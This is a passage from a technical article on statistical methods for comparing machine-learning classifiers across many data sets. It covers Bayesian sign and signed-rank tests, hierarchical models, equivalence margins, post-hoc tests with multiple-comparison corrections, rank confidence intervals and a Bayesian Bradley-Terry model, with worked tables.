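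The Bayesian signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. Each data set gets a random weight w_i, and all the weights together, including the imaginary data set's, follow a Dirichlet distribution. If z_i is A's lead on data set i and r is the margin, then

θ_A = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j I[ (z_i + z_j)/2 > r ],

with θ_E and θ_B defined in the same way. In words, the test averages A's leads on two data sets and checks whether the average is outside the region, for every possible pair. Unlike the ordinary signed-rank test, it doesn't require the differences to be symmetrically distributed.

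Averaging the leads in pairs lets a large win make up for a negligible one. AODE leads by 3.2 points on the iris data and by 0.2 on yeast. The sign test counts these as one win and one equivalence, but their average is 1.7 points, which is outside the region of equivalence. Several of AODE's wins are by 5 to 17 points, so the test that averages pairs differs from the sign test and gives a probability of 0.90 for AODE and 0.10 for equivalence.

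These are four of the ten comparisons in *Time for a change*, with the ordinary signed-rank test beside the Bayesian one:

| First and second method | Ordinary p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and J48-gr | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| AODE and HNB | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
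| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

J48 and J48-gr are significantly different but practically equivalent. The differences in the last two rows are both far from significant, but for different reasons. AODE and HNB are about equally accurate, so someone choosing between them can take the faster one. Naive Bayes and J48 almost certainly aren't, but each is much better on some data sets, so the test can't show which is better overall. Someone choosing between those two should try both.

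### The hierarchical model

Both Bayesian tests treat the average difference on each data set as exact, but it comes from cross-validation and contains noise. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* accounts for this noise with a two-level model. At the lower level, the cross-validation results on data set i vary around a true difference δ_i, with a noise level specific to that data set and the usual fixed correlation between folds. At the upper level, the δ_i vary around δ₀, the average for the population of data sets. They follow a Student distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution and so allows for a few extreme data sets.

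Because the model estimates both levels together, each data set's estimate depends partly on the others. This is called *shrinkage*. In a simplified version, where every data set is equally noisy, the estimate is

estimate of δ_i = w × (observed difference on i) + (1 − w) × (average observed difference), with w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ_n²).

Here σ₀ is the spread of the true differences across data sets and σ_n is the noise in each observed difference. Suppose A leads by one point on average and the true differences have a spread of one point. If A appears to lead by six points on a data set where the noise is two points, then w is 0.2 and the estimate of A's true lead there shrinks to two points. If the noise were half a point, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be five points.

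Corani and colleagues checked the estimates in a simulation where the true differences were known. After ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, the ordinary average was typically wrong by 1.9 points, nearly twice the one-point margin of equivalence. Shrinkage reduced this error to 1.3 points with five data sets and 1.1 with 50. Counting how many observed differences fall within the margin can therefore be quite inaccurate when the data sets are small.

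Possible values for the population's average, spread and tail weight are drawn from the hierarchical model's posterior. Each draw implies a probability that the difference on a new data set will fall to the left of the region of equivalence, inside it or to the right. The verdict is the share of draws in which each of these three outcomes is the most probable. It applies to a future data set, not just those in the sample. For naive Bayes and AODE, the shares are 0.72 for AODE and 0.28 for equivalence, which is less certain than the result of the Bayesian signed-rank test.

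#### Errors and power

Corani and colleagues also simulated two methods with a known average difference, 500 times for each collection size from 10 to 50 data sets. They compared the hierarchical model, with a cut-off of 0.95, to the ordinary signed-rank test at the 0.05 level. With 50 data sets, the results were:

| True average difference | Signed-rank test finds a difference | Model declares a difference | Model declares equivalence |
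|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5% | never | about 70% |
| Half a point | about 25% | never | about 40% |

The signed-rank test is correct in the second row, because the methods do differ, but few users need to know only that. The model made no false claims partly because the true differences came from a distribution of the kind it assumes, and the average was never close to the edge of the region, where false claims are most likely.

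When the true average was 1.5 to 3 points, the model had less power than the signed-rank test and found a difference less often, especially just outside the region. Above two points the two were similar. Some loss of power is unavoidable, because showing that a lead exceeds one point takes more evidence than showing that it exceeds zero.

In a harder test, Corani and colleagues compared a linear classifier with a decision tree on artificial data sets that did not follow the model's assumptions. The linear classifier was better by two points on average, and by more than one point in 65 percent of the 54 settings. The signed-rank test found a difference in 28 percent of 200 trials with 36 data sets each, and the hierarchical model in 27.5 percent, so both usually missed a lead that most people would care about.

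In another 44 percent of those trials, no probability reached the model's cut-off, but the probability for the linear classifier was at least three times that of either alternative. In 2 percent, the model wrongly gave equivalence the highest probability, by the same factor.

### Equivalence tests without a prior

Benavoli and colleagues present the ability to declare two methods equivalent as an advantage of Bayesian tests. An ordinary test of "no difference" cannot do this, but an equivalence test, another kind of significance test, can. Its null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least the margin, and the researcher has to reject it in both directions. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the region. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* mentions equivalence tests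 in a footnote and notes that they are uncommon in computing.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which compares systems that recognise emotions in text, uses this test with a margin of 0.02 on the F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. The score difference is averaged over 8 or 10 test sets. Two systems are "equivalent" if the interval fits inside the margin, "different" if it doesn't and the ordinary test is significant, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Because the margin is checked first, systems with a tiny but significant difference count as equivalent.

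This test can show equivalence only if the confidence interval is narrower than 0.04, so a comparison cannot pass just because it is small or noisy. Both approaches allow three conclusions. The Bayesian version also gives a probability for each, but it requires a prior.

### Requiring a minimum winning probability

Even with a margin on the score, a test can favor a method that wins on barely more than half of the data sets. If A wins by five points on 51 percent of data sets and loses by five points on the rest, every difference falls outside the margin, and with 9,700 data sets the Bayesian sign test gives a probability of about 0.98 that A is better. The alternative is to put the margin on the probability that A wins, and ignore A's lead unless A wins often enough.

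*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* proposes such a rule for repeated runs on a single task. Bouthillier and colleagues call a result *significant* if the lower end of the confidence interval for the probability that A beats B is above 0.5, and *meaningful* if the upper end is above a threshold γ. They recommend claiming that A is better only if the result is both.

They set γ to 0.75 because this value separated random fluctuation from the typical size of published improvements in their five case studies, which covered images, text and protein binding. The threshold is therefore based on what researchers have published and gives little information about what users need. In simulations with 50 data splits, the rule had a false positive rate of about 5 percent and missed about 30 percent of the improvements that met the threshold. A rule requiring a minimum average difference,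 also based on typical published improvements, missed about 90 percent.

"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" calculates that 29 runs are enough to detect that one method beats another with probability 0.75, with a 5 percent chance each of a false positive and a false negative. Its formula is for a test that compares every run of one method with every run of the other. For counting wins on paired data sets, the sign-test formula gives about 38 data sets at the same error rates.

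The rule is lenient because it only requires the *upper* end of the interval to reach 0.75. If we apply it to data sets instead of runs and A wins on 33 of 51, the interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.77, so the lead counts as both significant and meaningful, although A's observed winning frequency is only 0.65. The rule does exclude leads that are clearly too small, such as 51 percent of 9,700. With a flat prior and 51 data sets, A would need 44 wins for a 0.95 probability that its true winning frequency exceeds 0.75, compared with 32 wins for the same probability that it exceeds one half.

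*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) compares models that turn molecules into lists of numbers, using Wainer's Bradley–Terry model for comparing learning methods. It sets a margin on winning probability, but doesn't use the 0.75 threshold. Two embedding models count as practically equivalent if there is at least a 0.95 posterior probability that one's chance of beating the other lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The researchers made this region wider than Wainer's to make fewer false claims of superiority and to make equivalence easier to declare.

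The width of the equivalence region largely determines how many data sets it takes to show that two methods are equivalent. If the methods split their wins evenly and no information comes from other pairs, it takes about 40 data sets for a region from 0.35 to 0.65 and about 380 for a region from 0.45 to 0.55. Few machine learning comparisons could include enough data sets to establish equivalence with the narrower region.

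A margin on winning probability ignores how small the wins are, which is the opposite weakness to that of a margin on the score. J48-gr could pass any threshold by winning nearly every data set by a hundredth of a point. A combined test counts only wins that exceed the score margin and requires them on more than half of the data sets. The probability that AODE beats naive Bayes by more than a point on most data sets is about 0.19, which is far less impressive than the p-value of one in a million.

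### Objections to a fixed margin

#### Does one point mean the same everywhere?

A margin of one point of accuracy assumes that a point matters equally on every data set, and ranks and win counts are used to avoid that kind of assumption. A fixed margin is even harder to defend in regression. *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025), a comparison of optimisation algorithms, treats differences below 10 units of the objective function as irrelevant. Multiplying the objective by 100 would turn a difference of 1, which is irrelevant under this rule, into a difference of 100, which is not.

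Some researchers try to derive a margin without units. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of language models on software-engineering text, sets the margin to a tenth of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two models' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This margin grows with the observed difference, so researchers can't fix it in advance. The standard deviation also mostly reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty, and it isn't clear why that should determine which differences matter.

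Wainer responds by putting the margin on the winning probability, which means the same thing for any metric, so researchers can interpret it without experience of that metric. Wainer also adds a *local* region for each data set, so that a difference counts as a win only if it is large enough relative to the noise in the cross-validation results. This stops negligible noisy differences from counting, but a difference can be large relative to the noise and still have no practical value.

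A simpler reply for the Bayesian sign test is to set a separate margin for each data set, which works because the test uses only the three counts. In the invented example with river levels, house prices and delivery times, a researcher could ignore differences below 5 centimetres, 1,000 dollars and 6 minutes. A's lead of 3 centimetres on rivers then counts as equivalent, its lead of 2,000 dollars on houses counts as a win for A, and B's lead of 12 minutes on deliveries counts as a win for B. Switching from minutes to hours changes nothing, because the margin is converted along with the data. The signed-rank test and the hierarchical model combine differences from separate data sets, so they would need the differences rescaled first.

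#### How much does the verdict depend on the margin?

It can depend on it completely. Here are the verdicts of the Bayesian sign test on AODE and naive Bayes with four margins, calculated from the published differences:

| Margin, in points | AODE ahead | Equivalent | Naive Bayes ahead | Probability for AODE | Probability for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 2 | 8 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |
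| 0.5 | 33 | 17 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 24 | 27 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 16 | 37 | 1 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could report either conclusion as nearly certain. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), a study of models that combine several types of data, reports a similar shift. As the margin widens from half a point to one point to two, the probability that the CoupledMamba model beats a simple baseline falls from 0.64 to 0.30 to 0.04, while the probability that the two are equivalent rises from 0.28 to 0.67 to 0.95.

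The usual reply, which the same study gives, is that changing the margin does not change the posterior distribution of the difference, only how it is divided. That is right, and it is a reason to publish the estimated difference and its interval. Another reply is that a test without a margin in effect uses a margin of zero, which people would rarely choose after thinking about it.

The margin should therefore come from outside the data. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) gives the example that a casino needs a much stricter standard of fairness for dice than a maker of board games. It recommends using a field's existing standards where there are any, such as the smallest difference that patients would notice in medicine, and otherwise checking a range of margins. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checks a range of margins for nine comparisons in evaluations of language models. It declares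 equivalence in one comparison at a margin of 0.005, three at 0.01, five at 0.02, eight at 0.05 and all nine at 0.20, and it never concludes that the methods differ.

When Corani and colleagues cut the margin from one point to half a point, the hierarchical model still gave a probability of 1 that J48 and J48-gr were equivalent.

#### How much does it depend on the prior?

The result usually depends much less on where the imaginary data set is placed than on the margin. In the one-point row of the table, moving it from the region to AODE's side lowers the probability of equivalence from 0.69 to about 0.64. Because its weight is fixed at 0.5, its placement matters even less in larger collections, but it can be influential with five or six data sets.

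The hierarchical model has more assumptions to check. Its results change little with the priors for the noise and for the spread of the differences, but they depend on the prior for the tails of the Student distribution. The probability that HNB is better than J48 by more than a point is 0.95 with one published prior and 0.87 with the more flexible prior that Corani and colleagues adopted. They preferred the flexible prior because its predicted distribution of differences matched the data better.

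## Comparing more than two methods at once

A comparison of K methods contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four methods give 6 pairs and ten give 45. Each test has its own chance of a false positive, and these chances add up. The seven search spaces of the 2014 ensemble study give 42. If no method differed from any other, 42 tests with a false positive rate of 10 percent would still produce about four false positives. Applying a one-sided test at the 0.1 level to whichever method is ahead would produce about seven.

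The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 42 independent tests at the 0.1 level, it would be 99 percent. Tests between pairs of methods from the same pool overlap, which lowers the rate a little. For example, testing all six pairs of four equal methods at the 0.05 level on many data sets gives a rate of about 20 percent, compared with 26 percent if the tests were independent.

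The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the correction works whether or not the tests are independent. For the sign test and the 2014 study, it has this effect:

| Two-sided threshold | Wins needed out of 22 | Wins needed out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no correction | 17 | 27 |
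| 0.05/6, for one search space | 18 | 29 |
| 0.05/42, for the whole study | 19 | 30 |

Comparing ESMBO, the ensemble built by sequential search, with its three rivals on each of the seven search spaces gives 21 comparisons. Six are significant without correction, and all six remain significant after correction for the tests in a single search space. Only two clearly remain significant after correction for the whole study, while three others, with 18.9, 29.6 and 29.3 wins, fall just short. The correction for six tests is appropriate for someone who only uses neural networks, but the correction for 42 is needed when an abstract reports the most impressive results from the whole study.

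### One test for the whole table

To compare several methods, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test, which checks for any difference among them. He prefers it to the better-known analysis of variance, which assumes normally distributed scores and sphericity (roughly, that the differences between methods all vary equally). Neither assumption is safe for scores from unrelated data sets.

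If all k methods are equivalent, every order is equally likely on each of the N data sets, so each method's average rank should be close to (k + 1)/2. The Friedman statistic measures how far the average ranks R_j are from that value:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ_j (R_j − (k + 1)/2)².

For the four versions of C4.5, the expected average rank is 2.5 and the observed average ranks are 3.143, 2.000, 2.893 and 1.964. The squared deviations add up to 1.105, and multiplying by 12 × 14/20 = 8.4 gives a statistic of 9.28. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, whose critical value at the 0.05 level is 7.81.

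Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that this version is too conservative and derived a corrected one:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²) = 13 × 9.28 / (42 − 9.28) = 3.69.

The critical value is 2.85, so Demšar rejects the hypothesis that the four versions are equivalent. The result doesn't identify which of them differ.

### Finding the pairs that differ

A *post-hoc test* looks for the pairs responsible. It needs to know how much the gap between two average ranks varies by chance. When all orders are equally likely, the difference between two methods' ranks on one data set has a variance of k(k + 1)/6, so the gap between their averages has a standard error of

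√(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

For four methods and 14 data sets, the standard error of the difference between two average ranks is 0.488. The post-hoc procedures all divide the difference by this number and vary only in how large the result must be to count as significant.

#### The Nemenyi test

The Nemenyi test compares every method with every other. It multiplies the standard error by a value q, taken from the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of k random quantities. At the 0.05 level, q is 1.96 for two methods, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten. The product is the *critical difference*, and two methods count as significantly different if their average ranks differ by at least that much.

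For the four trees, the Nemenyi test's critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The largest gap in average rank, between C4.5 with default settings and the version with both settings tuned, is 1.179, so the test finds no significant difference between any pair. Demšar concludes that the test is not powerful enough here. The Friedman test does find a difference because it combines the deviations of all four methods, while the Nemenyi test needs one pair to differ by at least the critical difference. In Demšar's experiments, the two tests conflicted like this in only a few cases out of a thousand.

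At the 0.10 level, the critical difference falls to 1.12. Default C4.5 is then significantly worse than C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf, but the data are insufficient to tell whether C4.5+cf belongs with default C4.5 or with the two better variants.

#### Comparisons with a control

Most papers that propose a method only need to show whether it beats the existing ones. That takes k − 1 comparisons with a fixed *control* instead of all k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Here the natural control is default C4.5, and the question is whether tuning improves on it.

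The Bonferroni–Dunn test divides 0.05 by 3, which gives a q of 2.394 and a critical difference that Demšar reports as 1.16. The gap of 1.179 for C4.5+m+cf exceeds it, but the gap of 1.143 for C4.5+m falls just short, so only the first is significant.

Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and relaxes the threshold after each success:

| Version compared with default C4.5 | z | p | Bonferroni–Dunn threshold | Holm threshold |
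|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| C4.5+cf | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure rejects the first two hypotheses and stops at the third. Relaxing the threshold after each rejection still controls the family-wise error rate. If the first rejection was a mistake, the family already contains an error, and later ones cannot add to the family-wise rate. If it was correct, at most two true null hypotheses remain, so dividing the significance level by 2 is enough. Holm's procedure therefore rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni–Dunn rejects, and sometimes more, with the same protection and no extra assumptions. The only advantage Demšar sees in Bonferroni–Dunn is that a single critical difference is easier to explain and draw.

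These smaller corrections are valid only if the researcher chose the control before seeing the results. Someone who picks the best-ranked method and then compares it with the rest has in effect searched all the pairs.

#### Critical-difference diagrams

Demšar also introduced a diagram that many papers still use. It marks each method's average rank on a horizontal axis, with the best on the right. A separate bar shows the critical difference, and thick lines connect groups of methods that do not differ significantly.

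At the 0.05 level, one line would connect all four trees. At the 0.10 level there are two lines, one joining default C4.5 to C4.5+cf and the other joining C4.5+cf to the two versions with m tuned. A line means that the evidence is too weak to separate the methods it joins, not that they are equal. Demšar calls it "a statistical nonsense" to read the two lines as two groups with C4.5+cf in both, because a method cannot belong to two different populations.

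For comparisons with a control, the diagram marks an interval of one critical difference on either side of the control's rank. Methods whose ranks fall outside this interval differ significantly from the control.

### Why the Nemenyi test finds so little

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) follows Demšar's framework to compare seven ways of explaining a model's predictions in words on six data sets. The critical difference in average rank was about 3.68, where the largest possible gap is 6. The Friedman test found differences on eleven metrics, but the Nemenyi test could separate only some of the pairs.

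The Nemenyi test can need many data sets to separate methods even when the results are perfectly consistent. If five methods finish in the same order on every data set, neighbouring methods have average ranks 1 apart. The test needs 38 data sets for its critical difference to fall to 1, or 184 with ten methods. A sign test on each pair, with a Bonferroni correction, would separate all the neighbours after 9 data sets with five methods and 11 with ten.

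The difference is large because the standard error assumes that all orders are equally likely, although researchers run a post-hoc test only after rejecting that assumption. If one method always finishes one place ahead of another, their rank difference is always 1, but the test assumes it varies as much as it would if the methods finished in random places.

### The other methods in the pool can change the verdict

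Average ranks depend on the pool, as the examples with added methods showed, so tests based on them do too. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, gave three examples. (The journal version appeared in 2016.)

In the first example, A and B each win on ten of 20 data sets by the same margin, so a test of those two alone gives a p-value of 1. Methods C, D and E are then added, and all three rank between A and B on the data sets where B wins, but none does where A wins. B's average rank is now 1.5 better than A's, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between two evenly matched methods counts as significant.

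In the second example, the test on average ranks usually fails to detect a real difference. B is truly better than A and beats it on about 86 percent of data sets. Three much stronger methods always finish ahead of both, so the gap between the average ranks of A and B is the same as if they were compared alone. But the standard error is √5 times as large, because the formula now contains five methods instead of two. With 20 data sets, B would have to beat A on every one for the difference to be significant. The test on average ranks has a power of 0.046 here, while the sign test has 0.94.

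The third example uses real results for seven classifiers on 54 data sets. Whether HNB differs significantly from naive Bayes depends on which other classifiers are in the pool. The difference is significant in seven of the ten possible pools of four that include both. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the two methods gives p = 0.0002 regardless of the pool.

If one method differs and the rest are equal, the test also doesn't guarantee that the chance of any false positive among the equal ones (the family-wise error rate) stays within 5 percent.

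Benavoli and colleagues recommend a sign test or a Wilcoxon test for each pair, followed by a correction for the number of pairs. Each p-value then doesn't depend on the other methods, but whether it counts as significant still does, because the threshold depends on the number of tests. A p-value of 0.004 is below the Bonferroni threshold in a pool of four methods (0.0083) but not in a pool of seven (0.0024). This dependence is easier to defend because it reflects only how many claims the researcher was prepared to make, and adding weak variants of a favoured method can no longer help that method.

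Average-rank tests test whether two methods have different average ranks in a particular pool of methods. That may be useful to know if the pool contains all the realistic alternatives, but it is seldom what researchers mean by "A is better than B".

#### The four trees again

In Demšar's data, with default C4.5 as the control, the Wilcoxon p-values are about 0.009 for C4.5+m, 0.013 for C4.5+m+cf and 0.9 for C4.5+cf. Holm's procedure compares the first two with thresholds of 0.017 and 0.025 and finds both differences significant, as it did with average ranks. The sign test p-values for those two comparisons are 0.039 and 0.022, and neither is significant after the correction.

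When all six pairs are compared, the smallest Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0085, just above the significance threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The gap is so small that treating tied data sets differently could make the result significant. Both analyses use the same data and differ only in the number of comparisons.

### Stronger corrections for all pairs

Some studies, such as reviews of existing methods, need to compare every pair of methods. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, described corrections that use the logical connections between the hypotheses. For example, if methods A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both, so at least two of the three hypotheses of equality must be false.

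Shaffer's procedure modifies Holm's to account for how many hypotheses can be true at the same time. Comparing five methods in pairs gives ten hypotheses, each stating that two methods are equal. After one rejection, Holm's procedure divides 0.05 by 9 because nine hypotheses remain. But if at least two methods differ, at most six hypotheses can be true, which happens when one method differs from four equal ones. Shaffer's procedure therefore divides 0.05 by 6.

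García and Herrera applied this to five classifiers on 30 data sets. Ten pairs were possible, and all the procedures rejected the first three easily. These are the next five:

| Pair | p | Nemenyi threshold | Holm threshold | Shaffer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 |
| Nearest neighbour and Kernel | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
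| Nearest neighbour and naive Bayes | 0.0101 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.0128 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.0247 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |

The Nemenyi test rejects four hypotheses, Holm's procedure five and Shaffer's six. The Bergmann–Hommel procedure rejects eight. It lists every combination of hypotheses that could all be true at once and keeps a combination if its smallest p-value is above 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses in it. It then rejects each hypothesis that appears in none of the combinations it kept. There are 51 combinations for five methods but 21,146 for nine, so the amount of computation grows quickly as methods are added.

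García and Herrera advise against the Nemenyi test because it can miss obvious differences. They suggest Holm's procedure when the number of data sets is large relative to the number of methods, and strongly encourage using Shaffer's in general. They reserve Bergmann–Hommel for methods that are hard to tell apart. They recommend publishing *adjusted p-values*, which already include the correction for multiple comparisons and can be compared with any significance threshold. For naive Bayes and CN2, the adjusted p-value is 0.247 with Nemenyi, 0.074 with Holm and Shaffer, and 0.038 with Bergmann–Hommel.

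García and Herrera calculated their p-values from average ranks, so each p-value depends on which other methods are in the pool. The corrections also work on pairwise tests, but Shaffer's procedure needs care with the sign test. For example, if three methods rank B, A, C on half of all data sets and A, C, B on the other half, then A and B each win half the time, and so do B and C, but A always beats C. Exactly one of the three hypotheses of equal winning frequency is then false, which Shaffer's procedure treats as impossible, so Holm's procedure is the safe choice for claims about winning frequencies.

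Any control of the family-wise rate becomes very strict when many methods are compared. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, analysed 44 models from TabArena, which form 946 pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, a sign test on TabArena's 51 data sets requires 41 wins for significance instead of 33. One can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all findings. Demšar thinks this is less suitable because the researcher has to decide what share is acceptable. This objection seems weak, since the researcher also has to choose the 0.05 significance level.

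### Confidence intervals for ranks

A leaderboard with 44 entries usually gives each entry one rank, but the corrected tests can also turn each rank into an interval. Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025), in *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, use a rule that Holm proposed in 2013. For m methods, the interval is

[1 + number of significantly better methods, m − number of significantly worse methods].

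In Demšar's comparison of decision trees, default C4.5 gets the interval 3 to 4 under the Nemenyi test at the 0.10 level, because two methods are significantly better than it. C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf get 1 to 3, and C4.5+cf gets 1 to 4. At the 0.05 level, all four get 1 to 4. Any method whose interval includes 1 could reasonably be the best.

Foucart and colleagues tested five ways to construct the intervals on simulated scores for 5 or 10 algorithms on 20 or 40 test cases. When the algorithms were equally good, a bootstrap method found a false difference about 30 percent of the time with 5 algorithms and over 90 percent with 10. The other four methods stayed at or below about 5 percent. The most powerful was the corrected Friedman test followed by one-sided Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. The Wilcoxon test requires symmetric differences, which the simulated scores had but real results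 may not.

Neuhof and Benjamini found the same weakness in the bootstrap. In their simulations with tied methods, bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for intervals from corrected pairwise tests. They distinguish *marginal* coverage, which holds for each method separately, from *simultaneous* coverage, which holds for all methods at once. A reader who picks the top entry after seeing the table needs simultaneous coverage, because marginal coverage doesn't account for that selection.

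They also predict a method's rank on a *new* data set. Their procedure finds a rank interval on each data set, then takes a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, only that the new data set comes from the same population as the others. For TabArena, they allowed an error rate of 5 percent on each data set and 50 percent in combining them, so the interval is only guaranteed to contain the true rank at least 45 percent of the time.

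The choice of what counts as one observation also affects how clearly a comparison separates the methods. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 language models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. The intervals clearly separated the models when they treated each answer as an observation, but overlapped when they treated each subject as one, and three models could then have ranked fourth. Only the analysis by subject supports claims about new subjects.

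These intervals also assume that someone looks at the results only once. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) notes that people check leaderboards repeatedly while the evaluation is still running, and constructs intervals that remain valid however often they look. A researcher who checks for a winner after every data set creates the same problem.

### The Bayesian Bradley–Terry model

A different approach is to fit one model to all the results. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, by Jacques Wainer, gives each method i a positive strength w_i and assumes that

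Pr(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

A method with strength 3 beats a method with strength 1 on 75 percent of data sets. The model treats the number of wins in each pair as a binomial count with this probability.

For convenience, the model uses the logarithm of each method's strength, β_i = log w_i. The prior assumes that the β_i come from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the model estimates σ along with the strengths. This produces shrinkage, as in the hierarchical model for two methods. If the methods seem similar, σ is small and the prior pulls the strengths together. A computer then draws thousands of sets of strengths from the posterior, and the share of draws in which A is stronger than B estimates the probability that A is better.

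Wainer illustrates the model with five classifiers on 20 data sets. Some of the results are:

| Pair | Wins, after dividing ties | Share of wins for the first | Model's winning probability | Probability that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost and decision tree | 19 to 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine and decision tree | 15 to 6 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine and linear discriminant | 15 to 5 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
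| XGBoost and LightGBM | 10 to 11 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Shrinkage helps explain the first row, where an extreme share moves towards one half. In the second row the estimate moves away from one half, because the model also uses the two methods' results against the other three. In the last row, LightGBM won more often than XGBoost, but the model puts XGBoost slightly ahead because it did better against the rest. The model is therefore open to the same objection as average ranks, although the other methods usually have only a small effect on the estimates. When Wainer compared three methods within a pool of 16 and then on their own, half of the winning probabilities changed by between −0.02 and +0.03. The model also cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each method a single strength.

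#### Ties, missing results and equivalence

The basic model does not allow for ties, so Wainer counts half of them as wins for each method, rounding up. XGBoost beat the decision tree 17 to 0 with three ties, which becomes 19 to 2. Rounding up when the number of ties is odd in effect adds an extra data set, which matters little with 100 data sets but is questionable with 20. Counting each tie as a full win for both methods, or dropping ties, fitted the data about as well as splitting them. Extending the model to include a probability of a tie gave a much worse fit.

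Unlike average ranks, the model needs no rule for filling in missing results. It simply has fewer wins and losses for that pair.

Two methods are practically equivalent if the probability that one beats the other lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and Wainer requires a posterior probability of 0.95 to claim equivalence. With 20 data sets, the highest such posterior probability was 0.49, for XGBoost and LightGBM. With 16 classifiers on 132 data sets, eight pairs met the 0.95 threshold under the model, while Demšar's procedure could show only that their differences were not significant.

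#### Against the Friedman route

Wainer compared the model with the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, and with pairwise Wilcoxon tests corrected by Hochberg's procedure, a close relative of Holm's. A pair counted as significant for the model if the probability that one method was better reached 0.95. The samples came from the results of the 16 classifiers:

| Setting | Pairs | Found only by the model, against Nemenyi | Found only by the model, against Wilcoxon | Found only by Wilcoxon |
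|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 methods, 20 data sets | 100 | 40 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 methods, 50 data sets | 450 | 187 | 126 | 6 |
| 5 methods, 100 data sets | 50 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 16 methods, 132 data sets | 120 | 41 | 21 | 1 |

The Nemenyi test never found a difference that the model missed. Wainer concludes that the model is more powerful, but nobody knows which of these differences are real, so its extra findings could be false. The model's threshold is also much more lenient, because a probability of 0.95 corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.10 with no correction for the number of pairs, while the other procedures apply 0.05 to the whole family of comparisons.

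### Does shrinkage make corrections unnecessary?

Wainer relies on a well-reasoned argument by Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) that multiple comparisons are not a problem in a hierarchical model. False positives arise because, among many noisy estimates, some are extreme by chance. A correction for multiple comparisons does not change the estimates but requires more evidence for each claim. A hierarchical model instead shrinks the extreme estimates towards the others, most strongly when the methods look alike, which is when false findings are most likely. If the model and the prior are right, a claim with a posterior probability of 0.95 has a 95% chance of being true, however many pairs are compared.

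The argument depends on that condition, which is doubtful here for two reasons. The first is that large differences between methods are typical under Wainer's prior. Its typical σ is 1, for which the better method in a typical pair wins about 72 percent of the time. Five methods provide little information to correct this, so the estimated differences between nearly equal methods shrink less than they should. Wainer tried several other priors and found that they fitted equally well, but most were just as broad.

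The other reason is more serious. Sixteen methods on one data set produce one ranking, but the model counts it as 120 independent matches. The consequences can be calculated for methods that are all equal. The estimated difference between two log-strengths is then about 4/K times the gap between their average ranks, so its true variance over N data sets is 8(K + 1)/(3KN). The model assumes independent matches and gets 8/(KN). It therefore understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3:

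| Methods in the pool | Factor by which the model understates the standard deviation | Equal pairs with a "winner" at the 0.95 cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 16 | 2.4 | 49% |

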